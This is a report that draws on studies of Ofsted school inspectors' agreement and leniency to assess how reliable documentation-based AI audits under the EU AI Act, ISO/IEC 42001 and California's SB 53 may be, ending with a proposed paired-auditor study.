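# What school inspection research implies for documentation-based AI audits

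## School inspection and documentation-based AI audits

In a school inspection, trained outsiders visit a school, judge how good it is and report what they find. In England, inspectors from Ofsted, the national school inspectorate, usually spend two days in a school, watching lessons and talking to pupils and staff. They also read records that the school has written about itself, and the school knows in advance that they will. Researchers have argued for decades about how far to trust the inspectors' verdicts.

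AI audits are much newer than school inspections. An AI audit checks whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets a set of requirements. Much of the checking that laws and industry standards now call for relies on documents such as policies, risk assessments, test reports and minutes of management reviews. An audit is documentation-based if its verdict rests mainly on records the audited organisation wrote or selected, rather than on the auditor's own tests or observations. First-hand evidence is whatever an auditor or inspector observes, tests or samples without the organisation choosing it.

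The word "mainly" makes this a matter of degree. A rough way to place an audit on the scale is to ask whether the auditor could still reach a verdict without anything the organisation supplied. The word "selected" matters too, because a developer that hands over genuine test results but decides which tests the auditor sees has still shaped the evidence.

### How Ofsted inspects a school

Freedman (2023), in *How could Ofsted and the Department for Education reform school inspections*, traces English school inspection back to 1839. For most of that time, inspectors advised ministers and schools and lacked the capacity to visit every school on a regular cycle. Parliament created Ofsted in 1992 to inspect every state school and publish every report, so that parents could choose between schools and the government could act on the bad ones. Freedman stresses that Ofsted is an inspectorate for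 schools, not their regulator. The Department for Education decides what follows from its findings, and Ofsted does not itself close schools or replace their management.

School inspectors are either His Majesty's Inspectors (HMI), who are permanent Ofsted staff, or Ofsted Inspectors (OI), who work for Ofsted part-time on contract. Many OIs are serving school leaders. A full inspection covers every area that Ofsted grades and takes place about once every four years, according to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2025). Monitoring inspections follow up on schools where Ofsted has found weaknesses.

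Older research often concerns a third type of visit, which Ofsted first called a short inspection and later an ungraded inspection. A smaller team visited a school that already held a good grade and checked whether the school still deserved that grade. The team could not award a new grade, but it could turn the visit into a full inspection. The current framework has no equivalent.

A full inspection normally begins with a phone call between 9.30 and 10 on a Monday morning, and the team arrives the next day. Ofsted can also inspect without notice, in which case the school gets about fifteen minutes' warning. Around the time of the call, the lead inspector reads the school's last report, national data on its pupils, parents' answers to an Ofsted survey, complaints, and local press coverage. The school wrote very little of this material, and most of it existed before anyone there knew inspectors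 were coming.

Later the same day, the lead inspector holds a planning call of up to ninety minutes with the headteacher and other leaders. Leaders give their self-evaluation, describing their strengths and priorities and saying where they would place the school on Ofsted's grading scale. They do not have to write any of it down, but it helps to set the timetable for the visit and can end evidence-gathering early. Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) says that inspectors may stop collecting direct evidence in an area if they have reliable evidence for a grade by the end of the first day and leaders share their view. Ofsted expects this mostly where the evidence matches what leaders said about themselves. This is a sensible way to use a short two-day visit, but a school that describes itself convincingly can end up with less scrutiny than one that does so clumsily.

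By 8am on the first day of an inspection, the school must hand over documents including its improvement plans, governors' minutes, analyses of attendance and behaviour, records of suspensions and bullying, and the register of background checks on staff. Ofsted also lists material it does not want, including individual lesson plans, predicted results, internal data tracking pupils' progress, and written evidence for each of its standards.

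The inspectors then visit lessons themselves, mostly on "learning walks", which are tours of the classrooms that a school leader usually joins. They do not grade individual teachers or lessons. They look through pupils' books to see what teachers have taught and what pupils have learned, and Ofsted tells them to weigh the books against wider evidence. In primary schools they listen to some of the weaker readers read an unfamiliar book. They talk to pupils with no other adult in the room, and to a group of staff picked at random. Leaders also give them a list of pupils who are disadvantaged, have special needs or face other barriers. The inspectors choose about six or more of these pupils and look at their lessons, their work and the support they get.

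Inspectors triangulate, meaning they check one kind of evidence against others of independent origin. Ofsted says records alone are not enough. It instructs inspectors to "avoid auditing paperwork" and to find out what leaders have understood from their own records and done as a result. On safeguarding, the school's duty to protect pupils from harm, inspectors must "probe further than simply the information a school presents". The evidence is only partly independent of the school's leaders, because they walk round with the inspectors and sit in on their meetings. Leaders can also object that what the inspectors saw was not typical, and the inspectors should then try to gather more evidence in the time they have.

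At the end of the second day the team agrees provisional grades, with school leaders invited to the meeting. Ofsted grades six core areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and wellbeing, and leadership and governance. Nursery classes and sixth forms get grades of their own where a school has them. The scale has five points:

- exceptional
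- strong standard
- expected standard
- needs attention
- urgent improvement

Inspectors start with the expected standard, which is the middle grade. If the school securely meets every expected standard in an area, they check whether it also meets every strong standard, and only then whether the work is exceptional. Missing a single standard rules out the grade it belongs to, although minor inconsistencies do not count as a miss. An area below the expected standard is usually graded "needs attention", unless inspectors find one of a list of serious failings that point to "urgent improvement". Safeguarding is graded separately as "met" or "not met".

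There is no overall grade, and this is new. For years each school got a single verdict of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate, and a poor mark in one area usually dragged the whole verdict down with it. Ministers ended that with immediate effect on 2 September 2024, as the UK government's *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform* records, on the ground that it gave parents little information and put schools under high stakes. Schools inspected in the following year received four separate grades on the old scale. The present report cards, with their five points, came in on 10 November 2025, and inspectors carried out more than 3,000 inspections in the first academic year under them, according to Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*

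The school usually sees a draft report card within 18 working days and has five working days to comment on it. Ofsted then sends the final version to the school and publishes it about a week later. A school with an area graded "needs attention" may get a monitoring visit. The worst verdict is "special measures", for a school that fails to give its pupils an acceptable education and whose leaders do not show that they can improve it. Other HMI must review that decision and the chief inspector must agree to it. The law then requires the government to turn a council-maintained school into an academy, a state-funded school run by an independent trust. A school that is already an academy may be moved to a different trust.

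These arrangements are about to change again. In early December 2026, the education secretary, Lucy Powell, was still drawing up changes with Ofsted and the unions (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report*). The chief inspector expects some of them soon and others next September (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*).

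### What AI auditors read

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed documentation requirements for AI. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include standalone software, such as programs that sort job applicants or mark exams, and safety components of products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, writes a technical file and a quality management system. The technical file describes how the system works, what data went into it, how the provider tested it and what risks remain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the file to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities and assessors what they need to judge whether it does. The file is therefore both the provider's argument for compliance and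 the main evidence for judging that argument. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for the file, which outside assessors must accept. The quality management system consists of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data, incident reporting and who is responsible for what.

A conformity assessment then establishes whether the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself, checking its own file and procedures before signing a declaration. No outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale, though authorities can ask for it afterwards. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, review some biometric systems and many products whose own safety law already requires outside assessment. Even in these cases, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid outside assessment by following official technical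 standards.

Where a notified body does take part under the Act, it starts by reviewing the provider's documentation and runs its own tests only as a fallback. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also obtain access to the trained model, but only on a reasoned request and after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

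None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and products a year later. In July 2026 the European Union moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered by the earlier date. Systems already on the market when their date arrives can generally stay there without an assessment until their design changes significantly. It will be some years before anyone can compare many of these files with what the systems went on to do.

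Duties on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents, already apply. They took effect on 2 August 2025 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), and the July amendments did not defer them (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. For its most capable models, a signatory writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger, and a report on each such model before release. It sends both to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, and publishes summaries where these would help to manage the risks.

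The developer does most of the testing behind these documents. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself. The July regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one is not presumed to comply with the Act.

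Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. The international standard, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk and impact assessments, staff roles and internal reviews. The company writes the documents and hires a certification body to examine them. The auditors first read the documents to see whether a management system exists on paper, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company operates it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year. The interviews and records provide some first-hand evidence about management, but the auditors have no duty to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its model would fail a safety test that nobody has run.

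In the United States, comparable duties come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. Developers commonly put this material in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

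Anyone can read these publications, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not require an independent audit or state testing of the model, and nobody issues an official verdict. Journalists, researchers, customers and rival companies read the system card and form their own judgments, and most of them have no other evidence.

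These regimes provide less first-hand evidence than an Ofsted visit. Inspectors could still learn about a school from its lessons, books and pupils if they had none of its documents. Without the developer's documents, a reader of system cards would have only what they could learn by using the product, and an ISO auditor would have a few interviews.

### The argument for relying on a passed audit

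People who treat a passed audit as a reason to trust a developer take several things for granted, whether or not they spell them out. Written down, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Competent auditors who read the same file reach the same verdict.
2. That verdict tracks how safe the developer's systems are.
3. The demand for documents changes what the developer does, and not only what its file contains.
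4. The stakes of the verdict, and the auditors' own incentives, do not corrupt the evidence.

Therefore a passed audit is evidence of safety.

Each premise has some merit. Auditors seem likely to agree when the law fixes the contents of the file and they all read the same one. If they disagree, a pass depends partly on which auditor did the audit, so it is less informative. But agreement alone is weak evidence that auditors are right, because ten auditors who read the same misleading test report may all pass it.

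The argument's central claim is that verdicts track safety. A pass is evidence of safety only if safe developers are more likely to get one than unsafe developers. There is a decent case that they are, because a company that cannot describe how it manages risk probably does not manage it, and a false account is hard to keep consistent across hundreds of pages. But a company can also describe its risk management well because it employs good writers.

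The claim about changed practice supports the previous premise, and it is also a large part of the reason governments give for requiring audits. An audit could describe a developer accurately without changing it, but a documentation-based audit relies on the developer's documents. If the demand for documents produces nothing else, the documents no longer match the work they describe. Sociologists of organisations call this decoupling, and an auditor who reads only the documents cannot detect it.

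All the other premises depend on the one about stakes and incentives. A developer that could lose a market by failing an audit has a strong reason to make its documentation look good, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason not to check whether that documentation is accurate. An audit regime might therefore begin with honest documents and accurate verdicts and lose both once the verdicts have serious consequences.

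The conclusion claims only that a pass is evidence of safety, not proof of it. Each premise can be partly true, and the strength of that evidence depends on how far each one holds.

### How far evidence from schools can travel

This report draws on school inspection because people have studied these questions there for much longer than AI auditing has existed. Most of the school evidence comes from England, and applying it to AI is reasoning by analogy. A finding about headteachers in England can show that a certain kind of failure happens to competent and mostly well-meaning people, and roughly how large that failure was in one setting, but it does not establish anything about AI companies in California.

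Most of the English evidence is also dated, because it concerns the old four-grade system or earlier versions of it, and Ofsted tells parents that they cannot compare the new grades with the old ones. The criteria also keep changing in smaller ways. Whittaker (2026) reports in *What's changing in Ofsted inspections from September?* that Ofsted revised its inspection toolkit for September 2026, less than a year after introducing it, so that inspectors pay more attention to pupils who face barriers to learning.

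Some differences between the two settings make the school findings look optimistic as a guide to AI audits. Ofsted inspectors watch lessons as well as read documents, yet documents still cause trouble. Many AI audits lack a comparable check, so they would probably have the same trouble, though the school figures don't show how much worse it would be. Researchers can also look for patterns in the verdicts of thousands of school inspections a year and compare them with exam results. AI audits offer far less to study, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and the disasters their safety frameworks address are hopefully rare.

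Other differences favour AI auditors. A school inspector watches a lesson that happens only once, taught by a teacher who knows the inspector is there, and a second inspector cannot later observe the same lesson. An outside tester can put the same thousand questions to a model repeatedly, and a colleague can use them to check the result. If the law or the developer gives them access to the model, AI auditors could in principle have better first-hand evidence than any school inspector has had.

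## Agreement between inspectors

The argument for trusting a passed audit depends on competent auditors reaching the same verdict when they read the same file. Researchers test whether this holds for school inspectors by asking two of them to judge the same school, lesson or pile of exercise books separately, and counting how often they agree. The rate of agreement is a measure of inter-rater reliability.

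Reliability is different from validity, which is how well a verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Two inspectors who judged schools by how tidy the corridors were would agree nearly every time, but parents would learn very little about the teaching from their grades.

### Two inspectors in one school

Critics had long complained that Ofsted did too little to show its inspectors were consistent. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) was a response to this criticism and one of the first published tests of agreement across a whole inspection. It used short inspections, the one-day checks on "good" schools. An inspector could decide that the school was still good, that it might now be outstanding, or that there was too little evidence to confirm that it was good. Any decision except "still good" converted the visit into a full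 inspection.

Two HMI went to each school on the same day. The lead inspector carried out the real inspection and the second carried out a parallel one, giving way whenever both wanted to see the same lesson or person. Both attended the opening meeting with the headteacher, where only the lead inspector was supposed to speak, but otherwise they were meant to work apart. Each wrote down their current view of the school at three points in the day. At the end, each emailed a decision to Ofsted's regional office, and only then could they compare notes.

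Ofsted planned to do this in about 80 schools, enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within ten percentage points. It arranged 54. Headteachers at eight of the schools opted out, regional offices cancelled the second inspector at 17, often for lack of staff, and three schools turned out to be too big. That left 26 schools, of which Ofsted analysed 24. It dropped one because the two inspectors had gone through the school's data together beforehand, and another because a possible safeguarding problem had cut the test short. All the schools were primaries with 250 to 500 pupils, a size that one inspector could normally cover alone. All the inspectors were HMI, because Ofsted had not yet trained its freelance inspectors to do short inspections.

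The two inspectors agreed in 22 of the 24 schools:

| | Second inspector: more evidence needed | Second inspector: still good | Second inspector: may be outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead inspector: more evidence needed** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lead inspector: still good** | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| **Lead inspector: may be outstanding** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some of this agreement would have happened by luck. The lead inspectors decided "still good" in 14 schools and the second inspectors in 13. If each group had handed out its decisions at random in those proportions, both inspectors would have said "still good" in about 7.6 schools (14 × 13 ÷ 24). The same sum gives 3 schools for "more evidence needed" and about 0.2 for "may be outstanding", which makes 10.75 lucky agreements in all. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement the inspectors achieved beyond luck and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

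kappa = (22 − 10.75) ÷ (24 − 10.75) ≈ 0.85

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

This simple version treats every disagreement alike. Ofsted used a weighted version, which counts how many steps apart the two decisions were on a scale from "more evidence needed" through "still good" to "may be outstanding". One pair of inspectors differed by one step and another by two, for a total of three. Random decisions would have differed by a total of about 14.67 steps. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 3 ÷ 14.67, or 0.795, the figure Ofsted published. Ofsted had taken 0.7 as a sign of high agreement, based mainly on research into exam marking.

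Twenty-four schools is a small sample, however. A 95% confidence interval for 22 agreements out of 24 runs from about 74% to 98%, so the result is compatible with a second inspector deciding differently about roughly one school in four or only one in fifty. Ofsted warned against applying the result to other kinds of inspection.

The inspectors also did not work fully independently. Observers watched them at only four schools. At one of these, School R, the staff had not prepared for two separate inspections, so the inspectors did the same activities together and discussed whether to convert before deciding. Ofsted kept School R in the results. Inspectors elsewhere admitted to smaller lapses, such as interviewing the governors jointly to spare them a second meeting. Ofsted was "reasonably confident" that this contact made little difference. That may well be right, but any effect would probably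 have increased agreement.

Some of the cases were also easy. School C's headteacher had already concluded that the school required improvement, and neither inspector found a reason to doubt it. The authorities had annulled School N's test results from the previous year, which alarmed both inspectors before they had seen much else.

The option to ask for more evidence made agreement easier too. In the eight schools where both inspectors asked for it, full inspections kept two at "good" and lowered three to "requires improvement" and three to "inadequate". The pairs had agreed that something might be wrong, but they did not have to agree on how bad it was. Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act have a similar option. If auditors had to pass or fail a file on one reading, the Ofsted figure would probably overstate how often they would agree.

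### How inspectors' views changed during the day

The inspectors disagreed most about School J. Both read the school's written self-evaluation and then heard its leaders speak in the same meeting. The lead inspector thought the leadership was strong enough for the school to be outstanding. The second inspector was less convinced and could not even confirm that the school was still good. Both wanted a full inspection, for opposite reasons, and it found that the school was good.

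If the only question had been whether to convert, School J would have counted as an agreement and the score would have been 23 out of 24. The same could easily happen in AI audits. If two auditors both withheld a certificate, one because the developer's tests look weak and the other because a signature is missing, a simple count of verdicts would record an agreement.

School J's self-evaluation is the closest thing in this study to an AI developer's safety framework, because each is an organisation's own account of what it does well and how it handles its weaknesses. After reading the self-evaluation and discussing it, two trained inspectors were as far apart as the scale allowed. School inspectors reach this point by mid-morning and have the rest of the day to check the school's account, but an auditor who reads a safety framework and interviews the people who wrote it may not be able to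 check any further.

The forms inspectors filled in during the day suggest that the checking mattered. In 20 of the 24 schools, both inspectors completed the first form, usually around mid-morning. They disagreed in five of those schools, but three of the five pairs agreed by the end of the day. At School A, the deputy head did most of the talking in the opening meeting, which the lead inspector took as a hint that the headteacher was weak. The lead inspector changed that view after touring the classrooms with the headteacher. The second inspector had noticed nothing odd in the same meeting.

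At School D, the inspectors developed the same concern from different evidence. The second inspector interviewed the chair of governors, heard unconvincing answers about safeguarding, and would have converted the inspection at 10.15am. The lead inspector was touring classrooms at the time and became worried only later, after pupils mentioned bullying and the headteacher explained how the school tried to prevent it.

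Ofsted concluded that triangulation was an important source of agreement, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. A short inspection started from the presumption that the school was still good, and in two of the three pairs that came to agree, the inspector who changed position returned to that presumption. The lessons and pupils' work may have persuaded them, or they may have found no strong reason to depart from the default. School D is the clearer case for Ofsted's explanation, since the lead inspector there moved away from "still good" because of what pupils said.

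The other disagreement that lasted all day, at School O, arose because the two inspectors had access to different people. The lead inspector toured the school with the headteacher and interviewed the chair of governors. The second inspector had to rely on a less senior member of staff and a different governor, and thought the school might be outstanding, while the lead inspector thought it was good. Ofsted attributed this, with some reason, to the study's artificial design. But an AI developer can also choose which staff an auditor meets, so two auditors of the same company could easily hear from different people.

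### Watching the same lesson

Two years later, Ofsted tested agreement on single pieces of evidence in *How valid and reliable is the use of lesson observation in supporting* (2019). Ten HMI and four Ofsted researchers made 346 paired visits to lessons in 22 schools and 15 colleges, which mostly teach people over 16. Each pair watched the same lesson at the same time, usually for 15 to 30 minutes. The two observers scored it separately, from 1 to 5, on 18 indicators of curriculum, teaching and behaviour.

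Ofsted's *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by provider phase* (2019) gives these weighted kappas for the overall scores:

| | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Teaching | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

On the scale Ofsted used, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair", one between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate", and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial". The lesson study's figures are lower than the 0.795 from the short inspections, but the two studies are hard to compare because inspectors in the short inspections chose between three decisions about a whole school after a day's work, while those in the lesson study gave fine-grained scores after part of a lesson. Both observers in the lesson study also saw the same teacher at the same moment, which removed a source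 of disagreement present in real inspections, where two inspectors working alone could choose different lessons.

The college figures were so low that Ofsted decided the method did not suit colleges. When observers combined several lessons into a judgement of a department, they agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the behaviour indicators. Part of the problem was that they were using indicators designed around ordinary classrooms, and good behaviour in a practical class on perming hair looks different from good behaviour in a French class. An AI auditor who applies one checklist to both an exam-marking program and a coding agent could have a similar problem, however carefully the checklist defines its terms.

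Experience probably improved agreement. In schools, two HMI working together reached kappas of 0.66 for curriculum, 0.63 for teaching and 0.68 for behaviour, compared with 0.55, 0.56 and 0.53 when an HMI was paired with someone who was not an inspector. Longer visits may also have helped. Agreement on behaviour was 0.75 when observers stayed for more than 20 minutes and 0.55 when they left earlier. Afternoon scores tended to match better than morning ones. Ofsted attributed this to practice with an unfamiliar form, since the observers had received only one day of training. None of these comparisons was a controlled experiment, because Ofsted did not assign pairs or visit lengths at random.

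Inspectors may have agreed partly because they shared a general impression of the lesson. Scores for teaching and curriculum moved together so closely that a statistical analysis could not separate them, and inspectors said they found the two hard to tell apart. Ofsted thought a halo effect was possible, in which a rater who likes one thing about a lesson marks up everything else. If two observers like a confident teacher, their curriculum scores will match even if neither has learned much about the curriculum. A well-written safety framework could have the same effect on two auditors.

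### Judging workbooks in an office

Inspectors in the lesson study could see a classroom and talk to its teacher. For Ofsted's *Workbook scrutiny* (2019), nine HMI spent a day in an Ofsted office reading workbooks from three schools they did not visit, which makes it the closest school parallel to a documents-only audit. Muijs, then Ofsted's head of research, wrote in *Research commentary* (2019) that there were more than 300 workbooks. They covered English, mathematics, science, French, and history and geography, and came from pupils in five year groups between Year 3 and Year 9.

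At least two inspectors, working alone, rated each set of workbooks. They scored the books from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether pupils had built on what they learned before, covered the subject in enough breadth and depth, made progress from their starting points, and had enough chances to practise.

Agreement was moderate on the first three questions and just below moderate on practice. Ofsted took this as a sign that its inspectors rated reliably, which seems generous. None of the four scores passed the 0.6 that Ofsted called a good level in the lesson study it published the same month, let alone reached the 0.7 that it had treated as high agreement in 2017.

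Two auditors who each pass half of the files they read would agree on half of them by chance alone. With a moderate kappa of 0.5, they would agree on three-quarters. For the remaining quarter, whether the developer passed would depend on which auditor read its file.

The inspectors had particular difficulty with words of degree in the score descriptions, such as "some" and "considerable", and asked for clear definitions. One pointed out that people may disagree about what is adequate. Six of the nine inspectors had trouble telling a score of 1 from a 2, and four had trouble telling a 4 from a 5.

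Merging the scores at each end to make a three-point scale barely changed agreement on two of the questions, raised it on breadth and depth, and lowered it on practice. So the length of the scale was not the whole problem, since two inspectors can still mean different things by "considerable" on a shorter scale.

Missing context made the inspectors' judgements harder. One inspector explained that a judgement about coverage depends on what the school had planned to teach, since a Year 9 class might still be working through material for younger pupils. The inspectors were in an office with only the books, and could not ask a teacher. An AI auditor who reads that a model passed 95% of its safety tests lacks similar context if they don't know how the developer chose the tests, but auditors can usually ask the developer in writing.

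Subject expertise probably mattered too. Inspectors agreed more on primary workbooks than on secondary ones, where only the question about breadth and depth reached moderate agreement. Ofsted suggested that non-specialists could follow a primary science book well enough but struggled with secondary material. The lesson study fits this explanation. Observers' agreement on how well teachers used their subject knowledge was 0.69 in primary schools and 0.54 in secondary schools, and agreement was lowest in colleges, which teach the most specialised subjects.

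Muijs was less cautious than the evidence warrants in treating expertise as the cause of the weaker secondary lesson scores. The secondary workbook sample was small, and Ofsted did not report how well two specialists agreed on the same books. Colleges also differ from schools in many ways besides the difficulty of their subjects.

Still, the possibility should worry anyone who designs AI audits. The file on an advanced model may contain a biological risk assessment, a cybersecurity evaluation, statistics on how often the model deceives its users, and a plan for controlling who can copy the model. Hardly anyone is expert in all four. A team of specialists could share the work, but whoever combined their findings would still have to judge material outside their field.

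All nine inspectors were confident in the scores they gave within their own subjects, and six were confident in those they gave outside them. The inspectors were confident more often than they agreed, so an auditor's confidence in their own reading of a file is a poor substitute for having a second auditor read it.

The parallel with AI audits is less exact because pupils write in their books during lessons, mainly to learn, while an AI developer writes its file for the people who will judge it. A file that follows a set template should be easier to grade consistently than a pile of exercise books, because each answer sits under a known heading. But the developer also has more opportunity to give every reader the same favourable impression, and agreement that results from this is weak evidence about the system.

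### Permanent and freelance inspectors

Every inspector in the short-inspection and workbook studies was an HMI. But according to FFT Education Datalab, a research group that works with school data, freelance Ofsted Inspectors led about 80% of primary inspections between 2011 and 2019, excluding short inspections. If the freelance inspectors applied a different standard, studies of HMI alone could not have detected it.

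Using the records of more than 30,000 inspections, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023) found in *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* that HMI graded schools more harshly than freelance Ofsted Inspectors. According to the University of Southampton's *FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, across 22,754 primary inspections, 44% of those led by HMI resulted in one of the two lowest grades, "requires improvement" or "inadequate", compared with 32% of those led by Ofsted Inspectors. The gap was smaller overall in secondary schools, but HMI gave the lowest grade in 12% of inspections, compared with 8% for Ofsted Inspectors.

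These inspectors visited different schools. Ofsted tended to send HMI to harder cases, including schools that had done badly in exams or at their last inspection, so HMI would have given more low grades even if all inspectors had applied the same standards.

When the researchers adjusted for exam results, previous grades, absence rates and the type of inspection, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They could not adjust for everything Ofsted knew when it assigned inspectors, such as parents' complaints or safeguarding concerns. They think a real difference between the two groups probably remains, somewhat smaller than their estimates suggest, which seems reasonable. They decline to call it bias because the two groups might hold different professional opinions about what makes a good school.

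This kind of disagreement is harder to notice than the split at School J. Two HMI can agree almost perfectly, and so can two freelance inspectors, while the two groups consistently differ. Certification firms could develop the same pattern. Each firm trains its own auditors and reviews their work, so agreement within a firm might be excellent even if one firm passes files that another would fail. A consistency check within one firm would miss this. A firm's leniency may depend partly on who pays its auditors.

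The study also found that low grades were slightly more common in primary inspections led by women than in those led by men (36.4% against 33.1%), but found no such difference in secondary schools. The researchers doubt that the way Ofsted assigned its inspectors explains the gap, because the pattern held across inspection types and years. They found no link between grades and an inspector's experience.

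The weaker differences in secondary schools may be partly due to the greater amount of performance data available there, such as exam results. Critics at the time accused Ofsted of relying on this data too heavily, and the researchers suggest that inspectors may have differed less because of it. They also offer other explanations, including larger inspection teams and the smaller number of secondary inspections in their sample. If the data explanation is right, some of the consistency in secondary inspections came from inspectors relying on the same figures.

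### Tight criteria and professional judgement

The obvious way to reduce disagreement is to tell inspectors more precisely what to look for. Inspectors in both 2019 studies said that set indicators helped them concentrate. In the workbook study, the indicators also stopped neat handwriting from distracting them.

Ofsted pointed out in its 2017 study that markers often agree perfectly on multiple-choice papers but not on long essays. An inspectorate could likewise get closer to perfect agreement by asking only questions with plain answers, but it would miss much of what it wanted to know. Ofsted saw the same risk in shortening its scale for lessons from five points to three, since inspectors could then record fewer of the differences they noticed. Muijs added that indicators and scales encourage schools to standardise what they do and perhaps to game the system.

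Suppose auditors must judge whether an AI developer has a written rule for halting the release of a dangerous model, and whether that rule would stop a release in time. Almost any two auditors would agree on the first criterion, since they only have to find the rule in the developer's documents. They could easily disagree on the second, which is the one the public cares about. A regulator that wanted high agreement figures could get them by dropping the second criterion.

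Ofsted's latest grading system shows how hard it is to strike this balance. Under its "secure fit" rule, a school must meet every standard for a grade to receive it. This seems likely to make grading more consistent, because inspectors cannot offset a weakness in one place with a strength in another.

But a rule like this can also magnify small disagreements. Suppose a grade requires ten standards and a school meets all of them. Each inspector has a 3% chance of wrongly marking any one standard as missed, and the mistakes are independent. Two inspectors will agree on a single standard about 94% of the time. Each has only a 74% chance of judging all ten correctly (0.97 to the tenth power), so they will agree on the grade only about 61% of the time. These figures are invented, and Ofsted's inspectors overlook minor inconsistencies, which should reduce the effect. The problem still applies to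 any audit in which one failed item determines the overall verdict.

On 8 December 2026, the education secretary, Lucy Powell, announced that Ofsted would replace the "secure fit" rule with "secure judgment" and give inspectors more freedom to use their professional judgement when they grade (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Powell announces raft of Ofsted inspection changes*). Ofsted will also slim down the toolkits that inspectors work from (Tes, 2026, *How Ofsted is changing school inspection*). The change came in response to criticism from schools. Powell told MPs it sometimes felt as if "single data points have been driving judgements" (Powell, 2026, *Education Secretary Lucy Powell speech to House of Commons on accountability*). One aim is to better recognise schools' individual contexts (National Governance Association, 2026, *Ofsted announces further reforms to ease pressures on schools*).

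Inspectors with more freedom will probably differ more about how much weight a weakness deserves. But they may differ less often over borderline cases, because a minor disagreement about one standard will no longer decide the grade. It is hard to guess which effect will be larger, but Ofsted could find out by repeating its paired inspections before and after the change.

Ofsted has also argued that experts can reach different conclusions about a complex institution without either making a mistake. That is fair to the inspectors, but a parent who sees one verdict cannot know what another expert would have concluded, and neither could a hospital choosing an AI system based on its certificate. If auditors keep their freedom to judge, they should publish their reasons with the verdict, so that readers can tell whether it rested on something that matters to them.

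### Agreement between AI auditors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, already publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts gives the leading companies letter grades. The spread of grades in such an index matters as much as the average, because the average doesn't show whether the experts agree. If six experts all give a company a C, they agree that its safety work is mediocre. Three As and three Fs also average to a C, but in that case the experts disagree about something fundamental.

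The workbook study suggests that graders who have only a company's published documents will probably agree fairly well on whether a document exists and what it covers, but much less well on whether its contents are good enough. The rules themselves use terms that require judgment. The AI Act, for instance, expects providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Two auditors could agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

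Measuring agreement properly would require a paired-auditor study, which would be easier to run than Ofsted's. A second school inspector gets in the way of the first, tires the staff and gives the headteacher a chance to rehearse, whereas a second auditor can read the same file without changing it. Ofsted's target of 80 cases would be sensible, as it is enough to estimate an agreement rate of around 80% to within about nine percentage points. Too few developers make the most capable models to supply that many files, so most would have to come from elsewhere, such as companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or providers preparing for the AI Act.

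Two auditors from different firms would read each file without contacting each other, then record a verdict on each requirement, an overall verdict, and their reasons. Pairing auditors across firms would help detect consistent differences between firms, like the one Bokhove and colleagues found between HMI and freelance inspectors. Recording reasons would expose cases like School J, where inspectors reached the same decision despite holding opposite views. Some auditors should be specialists in the risks the file covers and others generalists. The researchers should assign them at random so that the study could test the effect of expertise, which Ofsted could only infer.

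The sample would need plenty of bad files. Suppose two auditors each pass 95% of files at random, without reading them. They will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. A certification scheme in which nearly everyone passes could therefore report a high rate of agreement even if its auditors were not distinguishing good files from bad. The researchers could write some of the bad files themselves, with known faults such as a test report that leaves out the failed runs. If both auditors passed such a file, the researchers would know that both were wrong.

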